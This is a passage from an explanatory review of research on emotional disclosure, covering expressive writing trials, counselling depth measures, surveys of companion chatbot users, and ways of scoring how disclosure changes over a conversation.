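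Ratings from people who read the essays would be better evidence about depth. Rude and colleagues cite two studies of this general kind. In one, interviewers rated how deeply people experienced their emotions while talking about something stressful, and higher ratings predicted better immune results. In the other, HIV-positive people whose essays showed more emotional expression and deeper processing tended to survive longer. Both findings are correlations, so healthier or more resilient people may have found it easier to engage deeply with their emotions.

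### Feeling worse first

Writing about a painful experience usually makes people feel worse for a while. In the 1986 experiment, negative mood rose most in the group that wrote about both facts and feelings, the same group that later did not make extra visits to the health centre. Students in both of Rude and colleagues' expressive writing groups also reported lower mood right after writing than the control group did. Anyone who judged the exercise by mood at that point would conclude that it was harmful.

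It seems that the bad mood after expressive writing passes quickly, some benefit appears within weeks, and much of that benefit then wears off. Across the 146 studies, Frattaroli found an average effect of .111 in those that followed people for less than a month and .064 in those with longer follow-ups. For psychological health, the drop was steeper, from .110 to .035. Frattaroli suggests that people may need to repeat the exercise from time to time. Accounts of expressive writing often say instead that the benefits take months to appear. The 1986 study gives that impression because it counted visits to a health centre, which take months to add up.

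The distress doesn't seem to cause the benefit either. The students who wrote only about their feelings were upset too, but their visits still went up. Writing about a best possible future helped people without upsetting them.

Patients can also feel worse for a time during therapy. In *No pain, no gain revisited*, Verkooyen, Broers and Dandachi-FitzGerald (2024) asked Dutch outpatients halfway through treatment about good and bad experiences in therapy, such as feeling more confident or more stressed. Among the 80 patients analysed, good experiences predicted fewer symptoms at the end of treatment. Bad experiences did not predict the result after the researchers adjusted for how ill each patient was at the start. They also describe a pilot study of 50 inpatients with chronic depression, in which those who remembered getting worse for a time during treatment were less likely to recover fully.

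A low mood in the hours after a deep disclosure is therefore weak evidence of harm. But the writing experiments don't support treating weeks of worsening as a stage of recovery, and the pilot study suggests that it isn't one.

### Experiencing and outcome in counselling

Counselling researchers have mostly studied depth with the Experiencing Scale. *The Client "Experiencing" Scale as a Predictor of Treatment Outcomes* (Pascual-Leone and Yeryomenko, 2017) combined studies that compared ratings on this scale with how clients were doing at the end of treatment. Some later papers quote the resulting correlation as −.19 and others as −.25.

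Clients who explored their feelings more deeply tended to finish with fewer symptoms. The correlation is negative because the outcome is a symptom score, on which a higher number means a more troubled client. If the researchers had scored improvement instead, the correlation would have been +.19 or +.25.

The link is modest with either figure. Experiencing would account for about 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in clients' outcomes. That makes it a poor predictor of how any one client will do, though a reasonable hint about what good sessions have in common. The correlation also doesn't establish causation. Deeper exploration may relieve symptoms, but clients who are already recovering may find it easier to look at their feelings, and a good therapist may bring about both exploration and recovery.

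The finding is also about experiencing and not intimacy, so it doesn't tell us that revealing more secrets leads to a better result.

### The fever model

The psychologist William Stiles has an explanation for why disclosure and recovery can seem unrelated even if disclosure helps. He describes it in *Understanding Responsiveness in Psychotherapy with Dr. William (Bill) Stiles*, an interview on the podcast Psychotherapy and Applied Psychology.

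In his early research, Stiles classified what clients said in therapy. He counted a statement as disclosure if it was about something subjective, which a listener could learn only by asking, and put objective information about the client in a separate category. By this definition, the bottle message contains almost no disclosure, because a witness could have reported nearly all of it. Stiles recalls that the share of disclosure in a stretch of therapy correlated with its rating on the Experiencing Scale somewhere in the .80s, but clients who disclosed more did not have better outcomes.

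Stiles compares disclosure to a fever. A fever helps the body fight an infection, but the patients with the highest temperatures tend to have the worst infections, so they are not the most likely to be well a week later. Similarly, people in distress feel a need to talk, and talking helps them, but those who talk the most are often the ones who had the most to recover from.

Suppose 200 people start with distress scores of either 40 or 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Over two months, everyone's score falls by 10 points, and the scores of those who disclose deeply fall by another 10. People who start at 80 are also more likely to disclose deeply.

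| Distress at the start | Disclosure | Number of people | Distress at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Shallow | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | Deep | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | Shallow | 20 | 70 |
| 80 | Deep | 80 | 60 |

In this example, disclosure helps everyone who tries it. But the deep disclosers finish with an average distress of 52 and the others with 38, so a researcher who compared only the final scores would conclude that deep disclosure was harmful. Comparing people who started at the same level of distress shows the 10-point benefit.

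High scores therefore occur both in people who are very ill and in people who are getting better, often in the same person at different times. Someone may disclose deeply in the worst week of her life because she is desperate, and again two months later because talking has started to help. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because they may come from someone who has little to talk about or from someone who can't bring himself to talk. The podcast's host, the counselling psychologist Dan Cox, says that depression can keep people from disclosing, so a person may score low because of the illness itself.

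The fever model claims that distress prompts disclosure and that disclosure then aids recovery. The first claim is plausible and explains a lot. The second is harder to show, because a missing correlation can't prove it. In the example, if deep disclosure did nothing, the deep disclosers would finish 24 points worse off than the others instead of 14. A researcher who found no gap could infer that something was helping the deep disclosers, but only after establishing how much more distressed they had been to begin with. Stiles says the proper test would be to let some people talk and prevent others from doing so. The writing experiments come close to that test, and they suggest that disclosure has a small benefit for some outcomes and none for others.

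The model also has to be consistent with the meta-analysis on experiencing. Experiencing can predict outcomes when disclosure does not, even if the two are closely related. If experiencing correlates .80 with disclosure and .20 with improvement, the correlation between disclosure and improvement could be anywhere from about −.43 to .75. Zero is well within that range, and small studies would scatter the results further.

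### When expression did not help

The fever model can explain why people who chose to disclose more are worse off, but not a randomised experiment in which writing itself left people worse off.

In *Expressive Writing Can Impede Emotional Recovery Following Marital Separation*, Sbarra and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 90 adults who had recently separated from a spouse to traditional expressive writing, expressive writing that told the separation as a story, or a control task. They also judged how actively each person was searching for meaning in the separation. Months later, among people who had been searching hard for meaning, those who had done either kind of expressive writing were doing worse than those who had done the control task.

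This result is a problem for the view that writing helps people make sense of events, since these people were trying to do that. One explanation is rumination: a man who already spends his evenings asking why his wife left may not be helped by instructions to go over it again, while writing an ordinary account of his day may give him a rest from the question. A depth score would rate his essays about the marriage highly and the account of his day near the bottom.

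The finding comes from a subgroup of a fairly small study and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, but it isn't the only reason for caution. Frattaroli mentions a small study in which men in treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder went to the doctor more often after writing, and one in which widowed people gained nothing from writing about their loss. Another study found no benefit for people with suicidal tendencies. However, highly stressed people benefited more than others in other research, so these results don't show that writing suits only people who are already fairly well.

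The attacks of 11 September 2001 allowed researchers to study people who chose for themselves whether to express anything. In *Expressing Thoughts and Feelings Following a Collective Trauma*, Seery and colleagues (2008) surveyed more than 2,000 Americans online. On the day of the attacks and over the next few days, the survey invited people to write about their reactions if they wished. Over about two years of follow-up, those who chose not to write had better mental and physical health than those who wrote. Among those who wrote, people who wrote more did worse.

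These results count against the assumption, held by many people at the time, that anyone who kept quiet after such a shock would have problems later. They also count against the idea that counsellors should urge everyone to talk straight away. They don't show that writing a few lines in a survey harmed anyone. People who felt worse probably had more to say, as the fever model predicts, and some of those who declined may have been coping well or talking to their families instead.

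The finding about length is the opposite of that from Rude and colleagues, whose students benefited from the acceptance instructions only when they wrote a lot. Those students all had to write for 15 minutes, whatever they felt. The people in the September 11 survey could stop after a sentence or write nothing, so the length of an answer was probably a better sign of how upset they were.

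## What deep disclosure to companion chatbots goes with

People who use companion chatbots choose how much to tell them, just as people chose whether to answer the September 11 survey. If those who confide more are less happy, confiding may have made them unhappy, or they may have confided because they were already unhappy. Something else, such as having few friends, could also cause both. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of people who use Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, friends, romantic partners or therapists.

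### The Character.AI survey

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its chatbots. The study first appeared as *The Rise of AI Companions*. Nature Human Behaviour published the final version, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, in 2026.

Participants rated six statements about their lives, such as "I feel lonely" and "I am satisfied with my life", on a scale from 1 to 7. Their well-being score was the average rating, with ratings of the negative statements reversed. Their disclosure score came from the seven-statement questionnaire on willingness to confide.

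Three of the seven statements listed in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* are about feeling less shy, less nervous or less embarrassed with a chatbot. Someone who finds other people frightening might agree strongly with all three without ever having told a chatbot anything very private.

The researchers measured companionship in three ways. When participants had to pick one main reason for using chatbots, only 11.8 per cent, or about 133 people, chose companionship. But 51 per cent used words such as "friend" or "partner" when they described their relationship with a chatbot. The third measure was the share of companionship-related sessions in the chat histories that 237 participants donated.

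Companionship use went with lower well-being on all three measures. People who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored 0.48 points lower than equally intensive users who gave other reasons. The gap was 0.32 points for people who described the relationship in companionship terms. More intensive use went with higher well-being in the two survey-based analyses, but the intensity scale includes a statement about being proud to use chatbots, so it partly measures how people feel about using them.

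### Who confides, and why they use the chatbot

Disclosure had a different relationship with well-being depending on why people used chatbots. Statisticians call this an interaction. In the model based on people's main reason for use, the part that concerns disclosure is:

difference in well-being = 0.08 × D − 0.28 × C − 0.38 × C × D

D is a person's disclosure score, in standard deviations above or below the average. C is 1 for people who mainly want companionship and 0 for everyone else. When C is 0, the last two terms are zero, so each extra standard deviation of disclosure goes with 0.08 of a point more well-being. For companionship users, it goes with 0.30 of a point less (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30).

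The table shows what this implies, compared with a person who has average disclosure and uses chatbots mainly for something else. (The paper calls its coefficients standardised, but the models' intercepts of about 4.5 indicate that well-being stayed on its seven-point scale.)

| Disclosure | Other main reason | Companionship | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.08 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
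| Average | 0 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| One standard deviation above average | +0.08 | −0.58 | −0.66 |

Companionship users who were reluctant to confide reported about the same well-being as other users. Those who confided readily reported clearly lower well-being.

The positive slope for other users is weak evidence of a benefit. It was barely significant (p = .049), and its confidence interval starts at zero. The evidence for the interaction is stronger (p = .002), but it depends on how the researchers identified companionship users. When they used people's descriptions of the relationship instead, the interaction shrank from −0.38 to −0.11 and was no longer significant. The corresponding model for donated chats did not converge, so it gave no stable estimates.

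The two measures identify rather different groups of people. Nearly half of those who did not choose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot still described one in companionship terms. Someone who mainly plays fantasy games with a chatbot but calls it a friend, for example, would count as a companionship user only on the second measure. The link with low well-being may therefore be specific to people who mainly want company, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only about 133 of them.

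The link is also too weak to be much use for judging any one person. The averages and spreads of the six well-being questions imply that the overall score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a slope of −0.30 corresponds to a correlation of roughly −.2 among companionship users. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 57 per cent of the companionship users with above-average disclosure would have below-average well-being, compared with 43 per cent of those with below-average disclosure. Above-average disclosure would therefore multiply the odds of below-average well-being by only about 1.3.

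Zhang and colleagues note that a survey taken at one time can't show whether disclosure or low well-being came first. They suggest that confiding in a chatbot might expose people to harm, and also that people with low well-being might be more inclined to seek company from a chatbot and open up to it.

### What people told the chatbots

A language model rated each message in the donated chats for disclosure, and the researchers then sorted the highly disclosing conversations by topic. Emotional distress came up in 60.8 per cent of them, suicidal thoughts in 18.0 per cent and substance use in 17.5 per cent. One user recalled foster parents who had called them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent". Conversations with low disclosure were more often about philosophy, work stress or trouble with learning.

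Some of this contrast is built into the ratings, since vulnerable content is enough for a high rating. The instructions to the model also put personal details such as age and location in the high category. "I'm 34 and I live in Ohio" could therefore rate high, while "I feel stupid right now" would not count as disclosure, because the instructions exclude passing emotions.

Fiction also makes the figures harder to interpret. Romantic role-play appeared in 68 per cent of the donated sessions. In one of the supplement's examples of emotional support, a user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy in an ongoing conflict, which reads more like a fantasy scene than an account of the user's life.

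With other characteristics held equal, people who were more willing to confide in chatbots were more likely to donate their chats, as were people with lower well-being. Each extra unit on the disclosure measure multiplied the odds of donating by about 1.5, and each extra unit of well-being multiplied them by about 0.8. (According to the supplement's text, donors also used chatbots more intensively, but its regression table shows the opposite.) The share of conversations about suicide may therefore be higher among donors than among Character.AI users in general. But donors chose which chats to donate and could remove sensitive passages first, which would make the share look lower.

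The researchers could have used these transcripts to test whether the depth of people's messages is associated with their well-being, but the paper reports no such result. All of its well-being models that include disclosure use the questionnaire measure, so their results may not apply to depth scores.

### One year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a second survey of many of the same users. Of the 1,182 people they started with, the researchers heard back from 439, on average about twelve months later. This time they used only three disclosure statements, such as "It is easier to disclose personal information to a character chatbot".

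People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more willing to confide a year later, even after adjustment for their initial willingness (standardised coefficient 0.28). Disclosure at the start did not predict how intensively people used chatbots a year later (−0.03, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.07) or whether they kept using them.

This counts against a simple escalation account, in which opening up to a chatbot leads people to use it more and more. It seems more likely that frequent use comes first and greater openness follows. But two surveys a year apart would probably miss a temporary rise in use caused by a bad month of nightly confessions.

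These figures also depend on how the researchers treated people who had quit. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 participants had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers set their disclosure to zero, although the lowest possible answer on the scale was 1. A fall in disclosure could therefore mean only that someone had quit. Among the 331 who continued, the link from early intensity to later disclosure was weaker (0.19 instead of 0.28), and disclosure still did not predict later intensity. Disclosure did predict greater use for companionship (0.17) when participants rated their own reasons, but not when the researchers identified companionship from participants' descriptions.

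The links with well-being were small. After adjustment for well-being at the start and disclosure at follow-up, disclosure at the start had no significant link of its own with well-being a year later (−0.04, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.05). Zhang and colleagues did find an indirect link, which they calculated by multiplying two coefficients:

0.29 × (−0.07) ≈ −0.02

The first number is how strongly early disclosure predicted later disclosure, and the second is how strongly later disclosure was associated with lower well-being. Their product means that a person whose disclosure at the start was one standard deviation above average would be expected, by this route, to have well-being 0.02 standard deviations lower a year later, or about 0.03 points on the seven-point scale. Among those who continued to use chatbots, the indirect link was −0.06, or about 0.08 points.

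Even this small link does not establish whether disclosure affects well-being or the reverse. Later disclosure and later well-being were measured in the same survey, so the second coefficient has the same weakness as the original study. People may have confided more that month because they were unhappy. The researchers also replaced later disclosure with simulated values for points between the two surveys. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as those points moved closer to the first survey. Each simulated value was a mixture of the two real ones plus random noise, so this test could not show what people had actually disclosed in between.

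In the same survey, people who disclosed more at follow-up also spent less time with others in person.

About 63 per cent of the original participants did not return, mostly because they were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who came back had started with lower well-being and had used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. Because of this difference in well-being, the fall in average life satisfaction from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second doesn't show that people became less satisfied. The researchers adjusted for dropout statistically, but no adjustment can fully show what happened to the heaviest users, who were the most likely to drop out and are the people for whom dependence is the greatest worry.

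### Experiments with personal conversations

Random assignment removes the problem that unhappy people may choose to disclose more. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closest to applying it to disclosure in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, and assigned each person to use text or one of two kinds of voice. They also gave a third of the people a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and another third an impersonal topic, such as how historical events shaped technology. The rest could talk about anything.

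In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that personal topics made people slightly lonelier than free conversation did (a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4), but also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5). In the revised version, they report no significant effects of the assigned topics or of text and voice. Reports that rely on the first version may still say that personal conversations increased loneliness.

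A weakness in the early analysis may help explain the change. It controlled for the time people spent with the chatbot each day, but the assigned topic had affected that time. People spent 5.1 minutes a day on personal topics and 6.0 minutes when they could talk about anything. Comparing people who spent equal time therefore undermines the random assignment, much as comparing only the longest essays did in the writing study by Rude and colleagues.

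People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so this finding is correlational, like those of the Character.AI surveys. People who were becoming lonelier for other reasons might well have talked longer.

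The trial found no effect from personal topics, which is some reassurance that a few minutes of prompted personal talk a day does not quickly make people lonely or dependent. The result is weaker evidence about deep disclosure, because a participant could answer the question about gratitude by describing his dog. Most participants (71.5 per cent) had never used a companion chatbot, and their average score for emotional dependence after the first week was only 1.45 out of 5. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether the conversations were better or worse than not using one.

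The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues had a third group besides those with and without memory, whose chatbot received a summary of a questionnaire the participant had filled in. Participants in all three groups rated their conversations about 0.1 of a point deeper with each session and felt closer to the chatbot. Personalisation made no significant difference to either trend. Depth and closeness rose together, but the researchers say their study can't show whether one caused the other.

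The study reported no measure of loneliness. To test over-reliance, the researchers asked participants to suggest unusual uses for a household object and counted how many impossible suggestions they accepted from the AI. The groups did not differ significantly, but a participant could reject the impossible suggestions and still be emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

One result concerns people's lives outside the conversation. After five days, participants without personalisation and those whose chatbot had a memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before, but those whose chatbot used the questionnaire were not. The study measured how people felt about asking, not whether they stopped, so it doesn't show that they began to withdraw from others. The researchers had changed the chatbot's instructions after a pilot in which it sometimes escalated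 the emotional content of conversations, so the results may be milder than those of a chatbot without such instructions.

Two other experiments compared chatbot use with other activities. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 new university students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Fortune (2026) reports that in a four-week experiment with 12,365 French adults, people thought well of their conversations with a chatbot but may have ended up lonelier. Because both experiments tested chatbot use in general, they can't show whether the people who confided most gained or lost more than the others.

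### Does the disclosure do the harm?

If confiding in a chatbot steadily harmed people, those who were readier to confide at the start should have had lower well-being a year later than others who started at the same level. The follow-up found little sign of this. Its confidence interval for the direct link allows a drop in well-being of at most 0.12 standard deviations for each extra standard deviation of disclosure. But that figure is an average over all users, and a harm confined to one user in eight could easily go unnoticed in it. In the original survey, disclosure was associated with low well-being only among people who mainly wanted companionship, and the follow-up did not test whether disclosure predicted a decline in that group.

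The second explanation is that unhappy people disclose more, as the fever model predicts. The donated chats fit this, since the childhood trauma and cruel foster parents that users described must have come before the chats. This explanation can also account for why the link depended on people's reasons for use. Someone who uses a chatbot for company may talk about his own troubles, while someone who uses it for entertainment may feel free to be "more personal" because she is writing a romance. A high score would reflect distress in the first person and enjoyment in the second.

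The most direct test of this explanation would be to check whether people with low well-being at the start became readier to confide over the following year. Zhang and colleagues had the data to do this, but the models they present use earlier disclosure to predict later well-being, not the reverse. More frequent surveys would also make it easier to see whether disclosure or well-being tends to change first. 404 Media describes a study in Psychological Science that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and found that higher chatbot use was linked with higher loneliness, although that study was about use, not disclosure.

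Having few people to talk to is the most obvious third factor. In the original survey, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more willing to confide in chatbots and had much lower well-being. The disclosure model adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the app, but not for the number of close ties. People with one standard deviation more close ties disclosed 0.10 standard deviations less, on average, and scored about 0.5 points higher on well-being. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate of the spurious link this omission could create between disclosure and well-being, about −0.05 points, which is much smaller than the −0.30 among companionship users.

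So a lack of close ties probably doesn't explain the whole result, unless it matters much more for companionship users than for others. But the count of close ties is a crude measure, and factors the survey didn't adjust for could also contribute. Social anxiety is a good candidate because it makes talking to people harder and lowers well-being, and an anxious person would tend to agree with the survey's statements about feeling less shy with a chatbot. A recent bereavement or divorce could have a similar effect.

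The donors provide some further evidence about the direction of the link between disclosure and well-being. Giving private chats to researchers is itself a kind of disclosure, and less happy people were more likely to do it. Participants uploaded their chats at the end of the survey, so sharing them could not have caused the low well-being they reported. However, donors received $20 on top of the $4 for the survey, so people who were short of money might have been both less happy and keener to take the offer, whatever they felt about sharing their chats.

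## What trajectory measures add

Most of the surveys of chatbot users asked people only once how readily they confide. A trajectory of scores can show whether someone is opening up, holding steady or drawing back, which a single answer can't. To compare trajectories, researchers reduce each one to a few numbers, some of which don't depend on the order of the scores.

### Measuring a sequence

Suppose a language model gives each of a user's messages a depth level from 1 to 4. These are five ways to summarise the scores:

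- Mean: the sum of the scores divided by the number of messages.
- Peak: the highest score.
- Time above a threshold: the share of messages that score at or above a chosen level, such as 3.
- Least-squares slope: the steepness of the straight line that fits the scores best.
- Return to shallower talk: the peak minus the last score.

The formula for the slope is:

slope = Σ (t − t̄)(s − s̄) ÷ Σ (t − t̄)²

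Here t is a message's position in the sequence, s is its score, t̄ and s̄ are the averages of t and s, and Σ means the sum over all the messages.

Now take two users who each send eight messages. One user's scores form a hill and the other's form a climb.

| Measure | Hill: 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Climb: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Peak | 4 | 4 |
| Share of messages at 3 or above | 50% | 50% |
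| Slope per message | 0 | 0.48 |
| Return to shallower talk | 3 | 0 |

In both sequences, the average position is 4.5 and the denominator of the slope formula is 42. The climb has a numerator of 20, so its slope is 20 ÷ 42, or about 0.48. The hill's rise and fall cancel out, so its slope is 0.

The mean, peak and time above the threshold are the same for both users because each sent two messages at each level. All three are static depth scores, even time above the threshold, because they don't depend on the order of the messages. The longest unbroken run of high scores does depend on order, but here it is four messages for both users.

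A slope of 0 is also ambiguous, because scores of 4 every night for a month have the same slope as the hill. Fitting a curve with a squared term separates the two, since the hill has a curvature of about −0.24 and the flat line has none.

The slope also depends on when the measurement ends. After four messages, the hill has a slope of 1 and the climb only 0.4, so the user who is about to return to small talk seems to be escalating faster. Errors near either end of a sequence change the slope most. If the model rates the eighth message one level too high, the slope rises by 0.08, but the same error in the fifth message raises it by only 0.01. Unless the formula uses dates instead of positions, messages sent a minute apart count the same as messages sent a month apart.

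### Healthy and harmful versions of each shape

A man waiting for a biopsy result might produce the hill by working up to telling the chatbot how frightened he is, then moving on to what he should ask the surgeon and what to cook for dinner. A student might produce the same scores by working up to saying that she has thought about killing herself, getting a reply that misses the point, and going back to her chemistry homework.

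A rising disclosure-depth score could come from a woman who takes eight weeks to describe an assault she has never mentioned to anyone and who reads the last message aloud to her sister that night. It could also come from a man who tells the chatbot a little more each week and cancels another evening with his friends each time.

The slope of the depth scores can distinguish a conversation that deepens and then eases off from one that keeps deepening. It can't distinguish the student from the man with the biopsy, or the woman from the man who cancels his evenings. Dependence can also grow while depth stays level. *When support becomes dependence* uses scripted conversations that move from ordinary support-seeking to rejecting human help in four turns, without changing topic.

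A trajectory shape could still be a useful warning if it were more common among people who come to harm, but researchers would have to follow users over time to find out whether it is.

### Change during school counselling

Counselling research offers better evidence that change matters. Geyer, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Depth of emotional experiencing and outcome in therapy with young people*, studied 60 pupils aged 13 to 16 with moderate to severe emotional symptoms. Each could have up to ten weekly sessions with a counsellor who listened with empathy and encouraged them to express their feelings. One of the researchers gave recordings of sessions 1 and 6 a peak rating each on the Experiencing Scale. The team compared these ratings with how far the pupils' distress fell over 12 weeks, measured on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 40.

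Experiencing predicted improvement when rated in session 6 (r = .51) but not in session 1 (r = .14, not significant). After adjusting for initial distress, the session 6 rating explained 11.6 per cent of the variance in improvement. Each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with about 2 points more improvement.

Measurement may explain part of this contrast. Ratings varied less between pupils in session 1 than in session 6 (standard deviation 0.79 versus 1.41), and a second rater agreed with them less often (kappa .55 versus .75). Both differences would weaken any measured link between the first session and improvement, even if that session mattered.

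To test change itself, Geyer and colleagues predicted each pupil's session 6 rating from the session 1 rating and used the difference between the predicted and actual ratings. Their averages and correlation imply that a pupil who started at 4 would be expected to reach about 4.5. A pupil who went from 4 to 6 would therefore have a change score of about +1.5, while one who stayed at 4 would have about −0.5. (The researchers then standardised these differences.)

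This change score explained 15 per cent of the variance beyond starting distress. The full model with the change score explained 38.5 per cent, about 3 percentage points more than the 35.4 per cent for the model that used the session 6 rating. With 60 pupils, that difference could easily be chance. The study gives fairly good evidence that it matters how deeply pupils explore their feelings midway through counselling, but much weaker evidence that it helps to know how deeply they explored them at the start.

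The pupils might have explored their feelings more because they were already getting better, but the session 6 rating also predicted further improvement between weeks 6 and 12. Neither rating, however, predicted how far distress had fallen by week 24. The rater did not know the outcomes or which session she was hearing, but Geyer and colleagues acknowledge that she may have sensed from a recording that a pupil was improving.

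Studies of adults have found mostly similar results. Geyer and colleagues cite Goldman, Greenberg and Pos (2005), who found that increases in experiencing predicted fewer symptoms and better self-esteem, even after controlling for early experiencing. But some adult studies found that clients who could explore their feelings well from the start did better.

All of this concerns experiencing, which can move in the opposite direction from intimacy. A girl might flatly report in session 1 that her father is in prison, and in session 6 work out why a remark about her shoes upset her so much. Her experiencing rating would go up, but an intimacy score would probably go down, and a chatbot company that tracked intimacy would then record her progress as withdrawal.

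### Changing words after a heart attack

Counting words is an easier way to look for change. In *Changes in language use mediate expressive writing's benefits*, Hevey and Wilczkiewicz (2014) randomly assigned 121 heart-attack patients to one of two writing tasks. The patients wrote at home for 20 minutes on three consecutive days. One group wrote about their deepest thoughts and feelings about the heart attack, and the other described their daily activities in the year before it.

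A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count then checked each word against a dictionary. It counted positive-emotion words such as "love", negative-emotion words such as "hurt", and cognitive-processing words such as "because" and "think".

Three months later, 89 patients were still taking part, and those who had written about their feelings reported better quality of life (d = 0.42). The groups had not differed significantly just after the writing, and they never differed in depression or anxiety.

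Within the group who wrote about their feelings, quality of life tended to improve more among patients whose use of positive-emotion words (r = .37) or cognitive-processing words (r = .32) grew more from the first essay to the third. The researchers had also expected a fall in negative-emotion words to help, but it was not linked to improvement in the same way. Both correlations come from only 41 people, so their 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about .07 to .61 and .01 to .57.

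Hevey and Wilczkiewicz say the word changes mediated the benefit, which would mean that writing helped by changing how people thought about the heart attack. Their analysis can't establish this, because it only correlates two changes within one group. Patients who were recovering well for other reasons may have found more good things to write about by the third day.

These counts have even less to do with privacy than the Experiencing Scale does. All the patients in the group wrote about the same kind of event, but the language they used changed. The sentence "I love these slippers because they're warm" would raise both of the counts that were associated with benefit.

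*Linguistic Markers of Processing Trauma Experience in Women's Written Narratives* (Martino, Onorato and Freda, 2015) shows how a summary score can hide changes between writing sessions. Twenty women with breast cancer wrote for half an hour on three occasions, three weeks apart. Average scores for negative-emotion words were 3.5, 7.7 and 8.1 among the ten women having chemotherapy, and 6.0, 8.6 and 6.8 among the ten having biological therapy, which came later in treatment.

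With three evenly spaced sessions, the least-squares slope is half the difference between the last score and the first. The slopes are therefore 2.3 and 0.4, and the second group's peak in the middle session does not affect its slope. The difference between the two patterns was not statistically significant, and the study measured no health outcome. If the difference is real, it may reflect the women's treatment more than how well they were coping, because those on chemotherapy had more recent bad news and harsher side effects to write about.

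Earlier studies of word change also conflict. According to Martino and colleagues, several linked better health to increasing use of cognitive words. But one study of hospital patients in Italy found a link only for emotional words, and a study of women with breast cancer found no link between word use and benefit.

### Telling rumination from development

A man who asks himself every night why his wife left will often use "because" and "think". A researcher who counts cognitive-processing words could therefore mistake rumination for progress.

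*Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* (Yang and Li, 2020) describes a distinction some researchers draw between two kinds of repetitive thinking. Unconstructive thinking dwells abstractly on a problem's causes, consequences and meaning, while constructive thinking is concrete and works towards a plan, decision or action.

A measure based on this distinction would compare each message with the user's earlier ones. A rater or a language model could list the events, feelings, causes, perspectives and plans in a message, and then calculate how many are new:

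novelty = items absent from earlier messages ÷ all items in the message

Suppose the man writes on Monday that he is worthless and that his wife was right to leave. On Tuesday he adds that she probably left because of his job. On Wednesday he decides it was because of how he behaved when her father died. These are new causes, so his novelty scores are above zero, but he reaches the same conclusion each time. On Thursday he writes, "We'd both stopped talking by the spring, so it wasn't only me. I'm going to ring my brother on Saturday." His depth scores might hardly change all week, even though Thursday's message contains a new perspective and a plan, and if he reports on Sunday that he made the call, he has also acted on the plan.

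New causes should therefore count for less than new perspectives, and plans for less than reports of having carried them out, since people can also promise the same phone call nine times. Even then, the measure would make mistakes:

- Repetition can be useful, if habituation is one way that disclosure helps. The sign to look for would then be falling distress, not new content.
- Some repetition is practical. A user whose chatbot has no memory of earlier sessions must explain the background every time.
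- Some plans are dangerous. If a user moves from thinking about suicide to planning it, the measure would record development.

The last mistake is the most serious, and it means that a system would have to check for crises separately.

There is a little evidence that people can learn to change how they go over a problem. Yang and Li trained ten students who often ruminated in unhelpful ways. In some of the five weekly writing sessions, the students described an upsetting event, then how they had coped and what good had come of it. Afterwards they were less depressed and more satisfied with life than nine students on a waiting list. But the trained students also did daily homework and got personal feedback on their writing, so the trial can't show which part helped, and it was far too small to be conclusive.

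Findings on who benefits from ordinary expressive writing are also mixed. Yang and Li cite an experiment in which people who tended to brood were less depressed afterwards than those who brooded less. But in Sbarra and colleagues' study of marital separation, people who were searching hard for meaning did worse after expressive writing. A high initial rumination score is therefore not a reliable reason to discourage someone from writing.

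### Co-rumination between friends

People can also ruminate together. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* quotes the standard definition of co-rumination: "excessively discussing personal problems within a dyadic relationship", meaning one between two people. They go over the same problems, speculate, dwell on bad feelings and encourage each other to keep talking. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas* gives the example of friends who discuss a girl's fight with her boyfriend repeatedly, from every angle.

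*Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks* points out that friends can offer reassurance, advice and help with coping when they talk about problems. Such talk seems to become harmful when it is excessive and dwells on negative feelings.

Co-rumination is associated with closer friendships, and also with more symptoms of depression and anxiety, at the time and later. Disclosure, closeness and distress can therefore increase together. Such a friendship would count as a success under social penetration theory.

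*Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* lists the nine aspects of these conversations that the usual questionnaire covers. Three of them are speculating about a problem's causes, speculating about its consequences and trying to understand parts of it. A girl who explained the same quarrel differently every evening would get a high score, which is another reason not to treat new explanations as progress. Respondents describe how they and their friends usually talk, so the questionnaire can't show how their conversations change from week to week.

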